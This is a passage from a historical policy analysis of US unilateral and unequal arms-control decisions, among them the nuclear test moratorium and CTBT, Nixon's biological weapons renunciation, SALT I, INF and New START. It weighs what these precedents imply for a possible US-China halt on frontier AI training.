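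Beijing insisted for about a year that it would test until a treaty took effect, and it wanted the treaty to exempt "peaceful" explosions. The Independent reports that it dropped both positions in June 1996 and agreed to stop testing once the treaty was signed. It then conducted one last test on July 29 and began its moratorium the next day, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1996).

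This sequence gives little support to the idea that threatening to resume tests restrains a rival. China tested after Clinton made the threat and stopped after he had failed to carry it out. By then it had finished the tests it wanted and was about to sign a treaty that would also bind the other nuclear powers. American restraint may have made that treaty easier to negotiate, but it did not get China to stop testing early.

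The release clause in the 1992 law had a similar outcome. It applied only to foreign tests after September 30, 1996, so it did not cover China's. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which lifted the legal prohibition, and North Korea followed in 2006, but no president has resumed testing. In practice, the clause helped to get the halt accepted without ending it.

### Why the leader could afford to wait

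The United States was so far ahead that seven Chinese tests hardly mattered. In October 1993 the Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton Should Avoid New Nuclear Tests* counted 38 Chinese tests against 942 American ones. China had 250 to 350 warheads and only eight long-range missiles, while the United States had about 9,000 warheads and would keep 3,500 even after planned cuts.

Later disclosures increased the known difference in test totals. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the official American total as 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992. The usual figure for China is 45. From October 1993 China tested about two and a half times a year. At that rate it would have needed roughly 400 years to match the American total.

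That comparison exaggerates the lead somewhat, since a country learns more from its tenth test than from its thousandth. A few well-chosen tests could have given China smaller warheads that fitted modern missiles. But Chinese improvements did not stop American warheads from working. A country deters an attack by being able to destroy what the attacker values, and the United States could do that to China with a small fraction of its arsenal.

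The halt also protected the American lead in weapons knowledge. The United States had the most test data and the best computers, and once everyone stopped testing, other countries could not easily erode that lead. This is still a common argument against new American tests. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports wide agreement among specialists that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would too and would use the chance to catch up.

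### Winning over the laboratories and the military

The three national laboratories that designed and maintained the weapons had the most to lose from a halt. Their scientists used tests to check their work, and senators relied on those scientists to tell them whether the arsenal was sound. Clinton won the laboratories over mainly by giving them another way to check their work.

That alternative was the stockpile stewardship programme, which Clinton set out in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-15* (1993), a month after the Chinese test. Scientists would take apart and inspect ageing warheads, detonate their ordinary explosives without causing a nuclear explosion, and use powerful lasers to study the relevant physics. They would then combine the results with data from past tests in computer simulations. Clinton ordered this work to proceed whether or not he later decided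 to test, and called for more money and new facilities.

He also told the Energy Department to stay ready to resume testing on six months' notice until fiscal year 1996, and on two to three years' notice after that. The laboratories therefore kept their staff, the Nevada site and the option to test again. O'Leary had already told him in September that the laboratories had "become convinced" stewardship was the best way to maintain the weapons without tests. She favoured the halt and may have overstated their enthusiasm, but she also argued that preparing for tests would take people and money away from the new programme.

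In 1993 Clinton wanted a test ban treaty that allowed hydronuclear experiments, which release a very small amount of nuclear energy, but by August 1995 he had decided on a "zero-yield" treaty that would forbid even those. In the White House's *Statement by the President on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), he said that the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him the stewardship programme could maintain the deterrent. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also supported the programme.

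In exchange for the stricter ban, Clinton attached six conditions known as safeguards. The United States would

- run the stewardship programme
- keep its laboratories modern
- stay ready to resume testing
- improve its monitoring of other countries
- improve its intelligence on their nuclear programmes
- be prepared to withdraw if officials could no longer certify an essential type of weapon.

The last safeguard gave the laboratories and the military a formal part in any decision to leave the treaty. Each year the defence and energy secretaries would report on the weapons, with advice from the laboratory directors and the commander of nuclear forces. Clinton said that if the secretaries lost confidence in an essential weapon, he was ready, in consultation with Congress, to use the treaty's withdrawal right.

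Some critics thought this was a poor bargain. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* pointed out that even JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, thought very small tests could add to long-term confidence in the weapons. It also argued that America would one day need new warheads and would struggle to develop them without tests. Stewardship addresses the second point less well than the first, because it was designed to maintain existing weapons.

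The halt has also been expensive. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government requested $4.2 billion for stockpile research, technology and engineering for fiscal year 2026. But the weapons have stayed in service for more than three decades without explosive tests, and in 2024 the head of the U.S. nuclear weapons agency said there was no technical reason to test.

### The Senate's vote and the rule of 44

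The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996, and the United States and China signed it that day. Clinton sent it to the Senate a year later, but Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up. Approval required 67 votes, and on October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 to 51, with one senator voting "present".

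The opponents argued that the treaty would hamper modernisation and that other countries could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The second worry had some basis, since Clinton himself had said in 1995 that existing monitoring could not reliably detect very small tests. The laboratory directors also did not give him the firm support he needed, telling senators in October 1999 that stewardship was promising but not yet proven.

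A few days before the vote, Clinton (1999) argued in *The President's Radio Address* that the treaty was the best way to stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons. America had already stopped testing, so the treaty would mostly have restricted other countries. This argument did not persuade enough Republicans, and only four voted for the treaty.

In 1992, 68 senators voted for an American halt that did not bind China, but in 1999 only 48 voted for a treaty that would have. The Republicans had gained seats and the politics had become more partisan, but the commitments also differed. Congress could amend its own law at any time, and the law lapsed if another country tested. The treaty would have been permanent, and Clinton's successors would have had to withdraw from it publicly. A Senate that tolerates a temporary national halt may therefore still refuse an international one that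 treats the country more fairly.

The defeat mattered abroad because of an unusual rule that the treaty can take effect only after all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology ratify it. Any one of them can therefore hold it up. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, but it still had no binding force.

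China can thus keep its signature and its moratorium without accepting inspections, and it can cite the American refusal when asked why it has not ratified. The drafters wanted to ensure that no nuclear power could stay outside a ban that bound the others. An AI agreement with the same rule would give the United States and China that assurance, but it would also let a much less important country on the list delay the halt indefinitely.

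### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Trump put the moratorium in doubt in October 2025, when he announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, quickly denied that explosions were planned, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that none had taken place by late September 2026. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017.

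On December 18, 2025, Congress re-enacted the 1992 ban and its release clause in almost the same words, without loosening the law. The provision is now in the U.S. Code as *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025).

Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The suspected explosions would be too small or too well hidden for outsiders to identify with confidence. One way to hide a test, called decoupling, is to set off the device in a large underground space that muffles the shock. American scientists recently blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how such a test would register on their instruments (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

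US officials have also raised the matter with Beijing directly. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal account of quiet talks about China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. By October the administration was seeking mutual visits to US and Chinese nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). The test ban treaty, which Washington rejected, allows on-site inspections only once it takes effect. Washington is now trying to negotiate separately for a kind of access that the treaty might have provided.

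### How far the comparison with AI holds

The United States stopped nuclear testing before China did and did not resume when China kept testing, even though US law allowed it to resume testing if another country tested. This shows that a leading power can maintain a halt that its rival has not joined, and it is evidence against the claim that Washington would never accept such an arrangement.

The best explanation for why the United States kept to its halt while China tested is that the American lead did not depend on further testing. A warhead that worked in 1992 still worked in 1996, whatever China had learned in between, and after four years without tests the United States was still far ahead of China in nuclear weapons. An AI model also keeps working during a halt, but much of its value comes from being better than the alternatives, and a nine-month halt could erase the whole American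 lead in AI.

AI developers are also nearly always working on a better model, so their position is closer to Reagan's in 1985, when he was modernising the arsenal and refused to stop testing, than to Clinton's in 1993, when existing weapons were good enough. The US government would probably accept a one-sided AI halt more readily if it came to see existing models as good enough for its military and economy.

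Buying the developers' consent would be harder too. The weapons laboratories worked for the government, which could guarantee their future and pay them to do other research. A few billion dollars a year would mean much less to a company as valuable as Anthropic. The government could offer safety research contracts and computing power, but these could hardly replace the income a company expects from its next model.

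An AI training halt could be reversed faster than the halt on nuclear tests. After 1996 the United States accepted that it might need two or three years to prepare a nuclear test. A halted AI company would still have its engineers and the chips it used to serve customers, so it could resume training within days or weeks. A release clause would therefore be more credible in an AI agreement than it was in the 1992 law. However, the company would not recover the months it had already lost, and being able to restart quickly would also let it cheat quickly.

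## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same. The renunciation went further than the later halt on nuclear tests, which left the American nuclear arsenal in place. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning biological weapons while secretly building the largest programme in history to make them.

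### The review

On April 30, 1969, Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for an urgent review of the chemical and biological programmes because he was worried about their structure and public image. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed, and in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969) he told the agencies to examine the threat, the possible uses of the weapons, the research and the options for arms control. He had warned Nixon about growing public concern. Thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah the year before, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

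The agencies found biological weapons hard to use. According to a National Security Council staff summary, a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. Retaliating with them would also be much slower than with nuclear weapons. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, thought that an attack might not become apparent for two weeks and that the United States would need another two weeks to respond in kind.

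Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, wanted to keep a full capability. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy gave their reasons on October 30, according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). He said the weapons would be highly effective against civilians, and that if the superpowers agreed on strict nuclear limits, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force it could not match. He added that some agents would give enemy troops a high fever for a week or more while killing few, which might help in capturing an island. He also argued that the military needed offensive weapons to test its defences.

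American officials knew almost nothing about the Soviet programme. Edward Proctor of the CIA told the meeting that the agency had no information on Soviet plans. Kissinger added only that a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort, which might have involved chemical weapons instead. Vannoy said that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" of determining whether a country could produce biological weapons. The chiefs saw this uncertainty as a reason to keep American biological weapons. The other agencies thought the weapons had so little military use that they were not worth keeping even if the Soviets had them.

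General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made their case to Nixon on November 18. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes. Wheeler presented the programme as cheap insurance, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two to three years. He measured the stockpile in pounds, not tons. He almost certainly left out weapons against crops, since the staff summary mentions 16 tons of wheat rust a year to replace what decayed.

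Later in the meeting Wheeler conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, though they wanted at least a minimal defensive research programme. Laird went further, saying that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them. He also favoured renunciation because he wanted to keep chemical weapons and feared that opponents of germ warfare would attack both programmes if the government went on treating them as one subject.

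Nixon kept the chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first. Officials thought they were useful on a battlefield because they worked quickly and forced the enemy into cumbersome protective clothing. The agencies also warned that giving them up unilaterally would remove "a major bargaining lever" in arms control talks, an argument they did not list among the reasons to keep lethal biological weapons. So in the same month, the same officials were willing to disarm unilaterally only where they saw little military value in the weapons.

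### Why Nixon could stop alone

The most important reason for the renunciation was that nuclear weapons already served the purpose that lethal biological weapons might have served. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked why the country would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction the United States wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked whether an epidemic there could be kept out of Eastern Europe.

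Another reason was that cheap weapons might spread. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a friend of Kissinger's, had visited the army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1963. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls an officer telling him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than a nuclear one. Meselson concluded that America should want strategic weapons to stay so expensive that almost nobody else could afford them. He made this argument in papers for Kissinger. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could.

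It is hard to say how much the danger of spread influenced Nixon. The agencies listed three arguments against keeping lethal biological weapons, and this was not one of them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* nevertheless calls it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, Nixon was partly trying to convince other countries that the weapons had little military use, although secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale.

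Nixon could also reassure the military that research would continue. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which Kissinger signed on the day of the announcement, limited American work to defence but allowed research into the offensive aspects scientists needed to understand. That answered part of Vannoy's objection, but it also allowed work that a foreign government might easily mistake for preparing a weapon.

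In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon promised that the decision would not leave America open to surprise by an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints", and that American intelligence would keep watching. This was optimistic, since he had opened the November 18 meeting by admitting how little anyone knew about the subject. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological weapons, which only Canada had supported until then. He hoped other nations would follow but set no deadline and threatened no response if they didn't.

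### The convention and the Senate

Once the United States had decided to give up biological weapons, a treaty seemed to offer it benefits for little further sacrifice. At the October meeting, Richard Pedersen of the State Department said that a country already limiting itself could support the treaty for what it would gain. Clinton made a similar argument for the nuclear test ban in 1999. Kissinger told Nixon that the British draft treaty had no on-site inspections, and recommended supporting it only in principle until officials had settled questions such as verification.

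The Joint Chiefs resisted again over toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. They wanted to be free to have toxins, however they were made, while the State Department wanted to give them all up. Meselson told Statecraft that the chiefs generally disliked the precedent of giving up anything. Nixon renounced all toxins in February 1970. According to Meselson, Kissinger said Nixon's main concern was how his authority and credibility would look if he kept them.

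The Soviet Union at first wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. Secretary of State William Rogers had discussed the proposal with Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko before Nixon's decision, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In March 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to deal with biological weapons separately, and that August it and the United States submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but allows work with disease agents for protective and other peaceful purposes. It has no inspection system. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

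The Senate took until December 1974 to approve the convention because of a dispute about an older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Nixon had sent the protocol to the Senate in 1970 but maintained that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. The Foreign Relations Committee, led by J. William Fulbright, would not approve the protocol on those terms and put off the convention until the two sides settled the matter. President Gerald Ford then renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except around American bases, and most first use of tear gas. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously, and the convention took effect in March 1975.

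By then the United States had destroyed its stocks, so the convention required it to give up almost nothing more. The Senate still took more than two years to approve the convention. Senators could delay an AI agreement in the same way over a related dispute, such as one about chip exports.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and greatly expanded this work after signing the convention. In 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation of institutes that used civilian vaccine and drug research as cover. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. By his account, one plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tons of anthrax in ten months of wartime operation. Scientists at other sites developed smallpox and plague as weapons and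 tried to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill. Alibek's numbers are one insider's estimates, but other defectors and later site visits confirmed that the programme was enormous.

The clearest early sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American diplomats raised the matter with Moscow, and Mauroni includes their telegrams in his collection. Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. He changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992 and they found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

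Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Alibek defected to the United States that year. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme.

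Alibek also said that he had believed the Americans were cheating until he toured their old facilities in December 1991 and found no weapons work. Nixon had publicly ended the American weapons program and meant it, but Soviet officials could not verify this any better than American officials could verify what the Soviets were doing.

### What each side had to lose

People often take the 1969 decision as proof that a state will stop alone if it places little value on what it gives up. The record supports this, especially because Nixon kept chemical weapons. But officials believed that biological weapons could kill huge numbers of people. The weapons had little value to the United States because it also had nuclear weapons, which were faster and more reliable.

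Frontier AI has no such substitute, since existing models could not do everything the next one could. Nixon ended a programme that cost very little and was defended only half-heartedly even by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A government that shares Bessent's fear of China pulling ahead in AI is unlikely to stop alone for the reasons Nixon did.

Meselson's argument applies better to AI, because it gives the leader a selfish reason for restraint. Training a frontier model is expensive, but distilling one is much cheaper, and anyone can download an open-weight model. If an American company builds a model that could help an amateur make a weapon, similar models may be available to anyone within a year. But a government can reduce that risk by restricting who uses the model, as Washington did in June 2026, without stopping the company from training another. Halting American training would also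 do less good if Chinese developers could reach the same level by themselves, just as Soviet scientists did not need an American programme to learn from.

The history gives less support to the other common lesson, that a rival will exploit a one-sided stop. The Soviet programme was decades old when Nixon acted, and its great expansion came after both countries had signed a treaty. So the Soviet Union was cheating on a mutual agreement, and there is little reason to think it would have held back if America had kept Pine Bluff open. It also gained less from cheating than the scale of its programme suggests, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. But the cheating does show that a treaty provides little assurance when nobody can inspect for compliance.

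A government would gain more by cheating on an AI halt than the Soviet Union did by cheating on the biological weapons ban. Soviet leaders could have used their anthrax only by starting a catastrophic war, whereas a secretly trained model could do useful research or find flaws in foreign software every day. Cheating would also do harm sooner. Thirteen years passed between the Sverdlovsk accident and Yeltsin's admission, but the American lead in AI is only a matter of months, so inspectors would have to catch a violation within weeks for the United States to respond before it lost its lead.

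Officials monitoring an AI training halt would have some advantages over the officials of 1969. Large training runs are hard to hide, while a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. But companies also use their chips to serve ordinary customers, so finding a busy data centre would not prove that anyone was cheating. An exemption for defensive work, like the one Nixon kept for germ research, would make cheating even harder to prove.

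## SALT I and the INF Treaty: limits that left a rival freer

The United States gave up nuclear tests and germ weapons unilaterally, but it negotiated missile limits with the Soviet Union, and twice accepted terms that left another country freer than itself. The SALT I agreement of 1972 let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did not bind China. Congress approved SALT I and the Senate approved the INF Treaty, both by wide margins. But senators insisted that the next agreement with the Soviet Union set equal limits, and in 2018 President Trump cited the lack of limits on China as one of his reasons for leaving the INF Treaty.

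### The launcher freeze of 1972

In Moscow in May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One was a permanent treaty limiting defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, barred both countries for five years from adding launchers for long-range missiles, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes. Satellite images showed how many launchers each country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried.

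Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Either side could exceed its starting number of submarine missile tubes only by dismantling one older launcher for each tube it added. Total launchers therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, which had 38 percent more.

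The administration's main defence was that the Soviet Union was building launchers and the United States was not. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, a Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into rough parity by May 1972. American briefing notes from that month, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), state that Washington had "no plans or prospects" for more land-based launchers. So the freeze blocked no land-based launchers that the United States had planned, while it halted the Soviet build-up, including that of the heaviest Soviet missile, the SS-9, although the notes also state that Moscow may not have intended to build more anyway.

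An assessment in the archive of a Virginia think tank, NIPP (2022), points out that this defence depended on comparing the limits with the forces supporters expected after five years without an agreement. Supporters left out each side's forces at the start of the talks, when the Soviet total was much lower.

Supporters also argued that the United States led in everything the freeze did not cover. It was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target (MIRV). According to the briefing notes, this would give its Minuteman missiles about 2,100 warheads instead of 1,100. It also had far more long-range bombers, and bases in Europe from which aircraft could reach Soviet territory.

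The five-year term made the inequality easier to accept. In a letter to Nixon, the U.S. Department of State called the Interim Agreement "limited in scope and time" and recommended seeking a joint resolution of Congress, which needs only a simple majority in each house. The permanent treaty on missile defences, which set the same limits for both countries, went to the Senate and needed a two-thirds majority. A president seeking approval for a short AI halt could try the same route as the Interim Agreement.

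### The Jackson amendment

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, did not believe that better American technology would long make up for having fewer launchers. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). If Soviet engineers learned to build MIRVs, the Soviet Union would have the technology as well as more launchers. Soviet missiles were also bigger, so each could eventually carry more warheads. Jackson was right about the technology, since the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973.

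He first proposed a release clause, in which the United States would threaten to abandon the agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a huge weapons build-up. After he dropped it, the administration accepted a demand for numerical equality in the next treaty.

In the Jackson amendment, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The amendment did not change the Interim Agreement's numerical limits.

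Opponents in the Senate also wanted equality, but they disagreed with Jackson about what to count. J. William Fulbright offered a substitute calling for "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", taking into account all relevant qualitative and quantitative factors. Frank Church accused Jackson of seeking "inequality in the name of equality", because the amendment did not count all the American weapons that could strike the Soviet Union (Congressional Record, September 14, 1972). Alan Cranston had just returned from Moscow, where American diplomats had told him they hoped the amendment would fail. He complained that the administration claimed to support the amendment but not Jackson's interpretation of it.

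The Senate adopted it that day by 56 to 35 (Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). Congress was never likely to reject the agreement itself. The House had approved it in August by 330 to 7, according to Voteview, and accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4 on September 25. Nixon signed the resolution five days later. Members of Congress were thus willing to approve unequal limits for five years, but most senators did not want a permanent treaty on those terms.

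### Equal ceilings in SALT II

Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts that American negotiators made equal numbers of missiles and bombers one of their main aims in the next round, SALT II. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev met in Vladivostok and decided to base the new agreement on "equality and equal security", according to a joint statement in the Ford Library. Each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs.

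Even with equal totals, the two sides had to decide which weapons to count. In a law review article, Firmage and Henry note that the Vladivostok ceiling left out American aircraft based in Europe and the British and French nuclear forces, all of which could hit the Soviet Union. The Soviets kept about 300 very heavy missiles of a kind the United States did not have.

When President Carter signed SALT II in 1979, its opponents used Jackson's standard of equal limits against it. In *The United States and SALT* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1979), a television debate, one side praised the treaty for setting the first equal ceilings on the two arsenals, and the other said the equality was only apparent. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one. Both countries broadly kept to the limits until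 May 1986, when Reagan said that the United States would no longer base its decisions on them. He accused Moscow of breaking its commitments and of not being ready for truly mutual restraint.

An AI agreement would lead to the same argument over what to count. A senator could accept equal limits on models but object that China had more electricity or engineers, and a Chinese official could object to the American advantage in chips.

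### The INF Treaty without China

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned both countries from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The ban did not cover similar missiles on ships and aircraft, as Courthouse News notes. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

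China had missiles in the range banned by the INF Treaty and gave up none of them, but the Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5 in May 1988. Reagan had negotiated it because Soviet SS-20 missiles threatened American allies in Europe, and the Soviet Union was giving up more than two missiles for every American one. China's medium-range missiles were few, and they could reach the Soviet Union but not the continental United States. Moscow therefore had a better reason than Washington to insist on including China, but it signed the treaty without China.

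China then built up its missile forces for three decades. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. American commanders could match them only with missiles on ships and aircraft, which were more expensive to keep within range.

### Why Trump left in 2019

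Trump announced on October 20, 2018, that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty. He cited a Russian violation and also argued that the treaty put America at a disadvantage against China, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The violation involved a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia said was legal.

The formal case for withdrawal concerned only Russia. In December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Moscow 60 days to return to full compliance. When the deadline passed, the White House said that more than 30 meetings over nearly six years had failed and that only the verifiable destruction of the Russian missiles could save the treaty. The White House did not ask China for anything. Trump said the United States could not be the only country "unilaterally bound by this treaty, or any other", Fortune (2019) reported. The withdrawal took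 effect in August, when Pompeo called Russia "solely responsible" for the treaty's end, according to the Arms Control Association.

Others in Washington gave China more weight. Senator Tom Cotton said that China had stockpiled thousands of missiles threatening American and allied forces in the Pacific, and he called withdrawal a good start (Arkansas Online). In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for missiles in the range the treaty had banned to the Philippines, a move that would make little sense as a response to Russia.

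Chinese missiles probably made Trump less interested in saving the treaty, but they had not been enough to end it. Washington accepted for 30 years that the treaty did not bind China, and left only after Russia had violated it. Under the 60-day offer, Russia could have kept the treaty alive, at least on paper, whatever China did. Trump probably would not have been pleased if Russia had accepted, since he had announced the withdrawal before making the offer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* notes that the announcement surprised many observers, because less than a year earlier his administration had published a plan for bringing Russia back into compliance.

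The INF Treaty let either party leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Although 93 senators had voted for it, an American president was able to make that judgment and end the treaty without Congress.

### New START and the demand for a third party

By 2026 the growth of China's arsenal had become a main American argument against limits that bound only Russia and America. New START, signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads until it expired on February 5, 2026. Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the limits, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

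In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, published the day after the treaty expired, Secretary of State Rubio (2026) called agreements between Washington and Moscow alone obsolete. He wrote that China had gone from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads since 2020 and was on course for over 1,000 by 2030. The United States has around 3,700, so China was still far behind when its growth became a reason to drop the limits. American planners worried that they would have to deter Russia and China at the same time.

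The State Department's arms control chief, Thomas DiNanno (2026), made the argument in more detail in Geneva, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He said that New START had covered "exactly zero Chinese nuclear weapons" and that China had used American and Russian restraint as an opportunity to expand. He did not show that China would have built less if the other two had been free to build more. He also complained that the treaty left out thousands of shorter-range Russian weapons, and Rubio added that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023. As with the INF Treaty, American officials objected both to a partner that cheated and to a rival outside the limits, and it is hard to separate the two objections.

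Trump tried and failed to bring China into arms control in his first term, as CISAC's *What comes after New START?* points out. Beijing usually answered that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House called for three-way talks (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026)).

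Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, the same day Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The three leaders' declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It contains no limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable.

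One hint of movement was that Xi's published remarks left out the demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But that morning Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building only if he gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". By early December, the United States had not begun negotiations on limits with Russia or China, and it has no agreed limits on either country's long-range weapons.

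Including every important rival makes an agreement fairer, and the Senate similarly demanded that developing countries be included in climate talks' commitments. But requiring every rival to join also lets any one of them block the agreement. If Washington refused any AI halt until a third country with a strong developer joined, it could end up with no limits on Chinese developers either.

### Unequal terms and later growth

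Senators in 1972 knew exactly how many launchers SALT I allowed each side and when the agreement would end, so they could weigh its inequality against American bombers and warheads. The INF Treaty's terms favoured the United States in 1988, but the problem later came from China, which the treaty did not bind and which was weak when the Senate voted. Nobody then could have reliably estimated how much Chinese missiles would disadvantage the United States in 2018.

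The terms of a developer-specific halt under a shared rule would look better than SALT I's. The same trigger would apply to American and Chinese developers, so the United States would not have a lower ceiling than China, and the agreement would meet Jackson's test if senators judged it by its limits. But they might judge it by its effects. SALT I froze the side that was adding launchers, while this halt would stop the leader and let the follower keep building until it caught up. An administration could not say, as Nixon's did, that the United States was giving up nothing it had planned to build.

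Church gave a reason such terms might be hard to negotiate at all. He argued that SALT I was possible only because the two countries were roughly equal, since a much stronger side does not need to bargain and a much weaker one will not want to. A lead of three to eight months is small by the standards of the nuclear race. Yet Trump says America is ahead "by a lot", and on Church's reasoning he would be more willing to negotiate if the Chinese caught up.

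Under a one-state rule, as under the INF Treaty, China would be an unbound rival from the first day and the harm would come later. The main difference is that it would come sooner than it did with the treaty. China took about 30 years to become a reason for leaving the INF Treaty and about 15 to become a reason for letting New START expire. A Chinese developer might close a six-month gap before the Senate had finished its hearings. Senators voting on an AI halt could not leave the problem of China to their successors, as senators could in 1988.

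The same applies to a shared rule that leaves out a third country. A developer there might be a year behind and seem as harmless as China did in 1988, but a halt with no end date would give it time to overtake everyone who had joined.

An administration might argue that advantages a halt leaves untouched, such as America's larger supply of chips, compensate for it. Those advantages would have to last at least as long as the halt. When SALT I was signed in 1972, the comparable American advantage was MIRV, and the Soviet Union was testing its own MIRVs within about a year.

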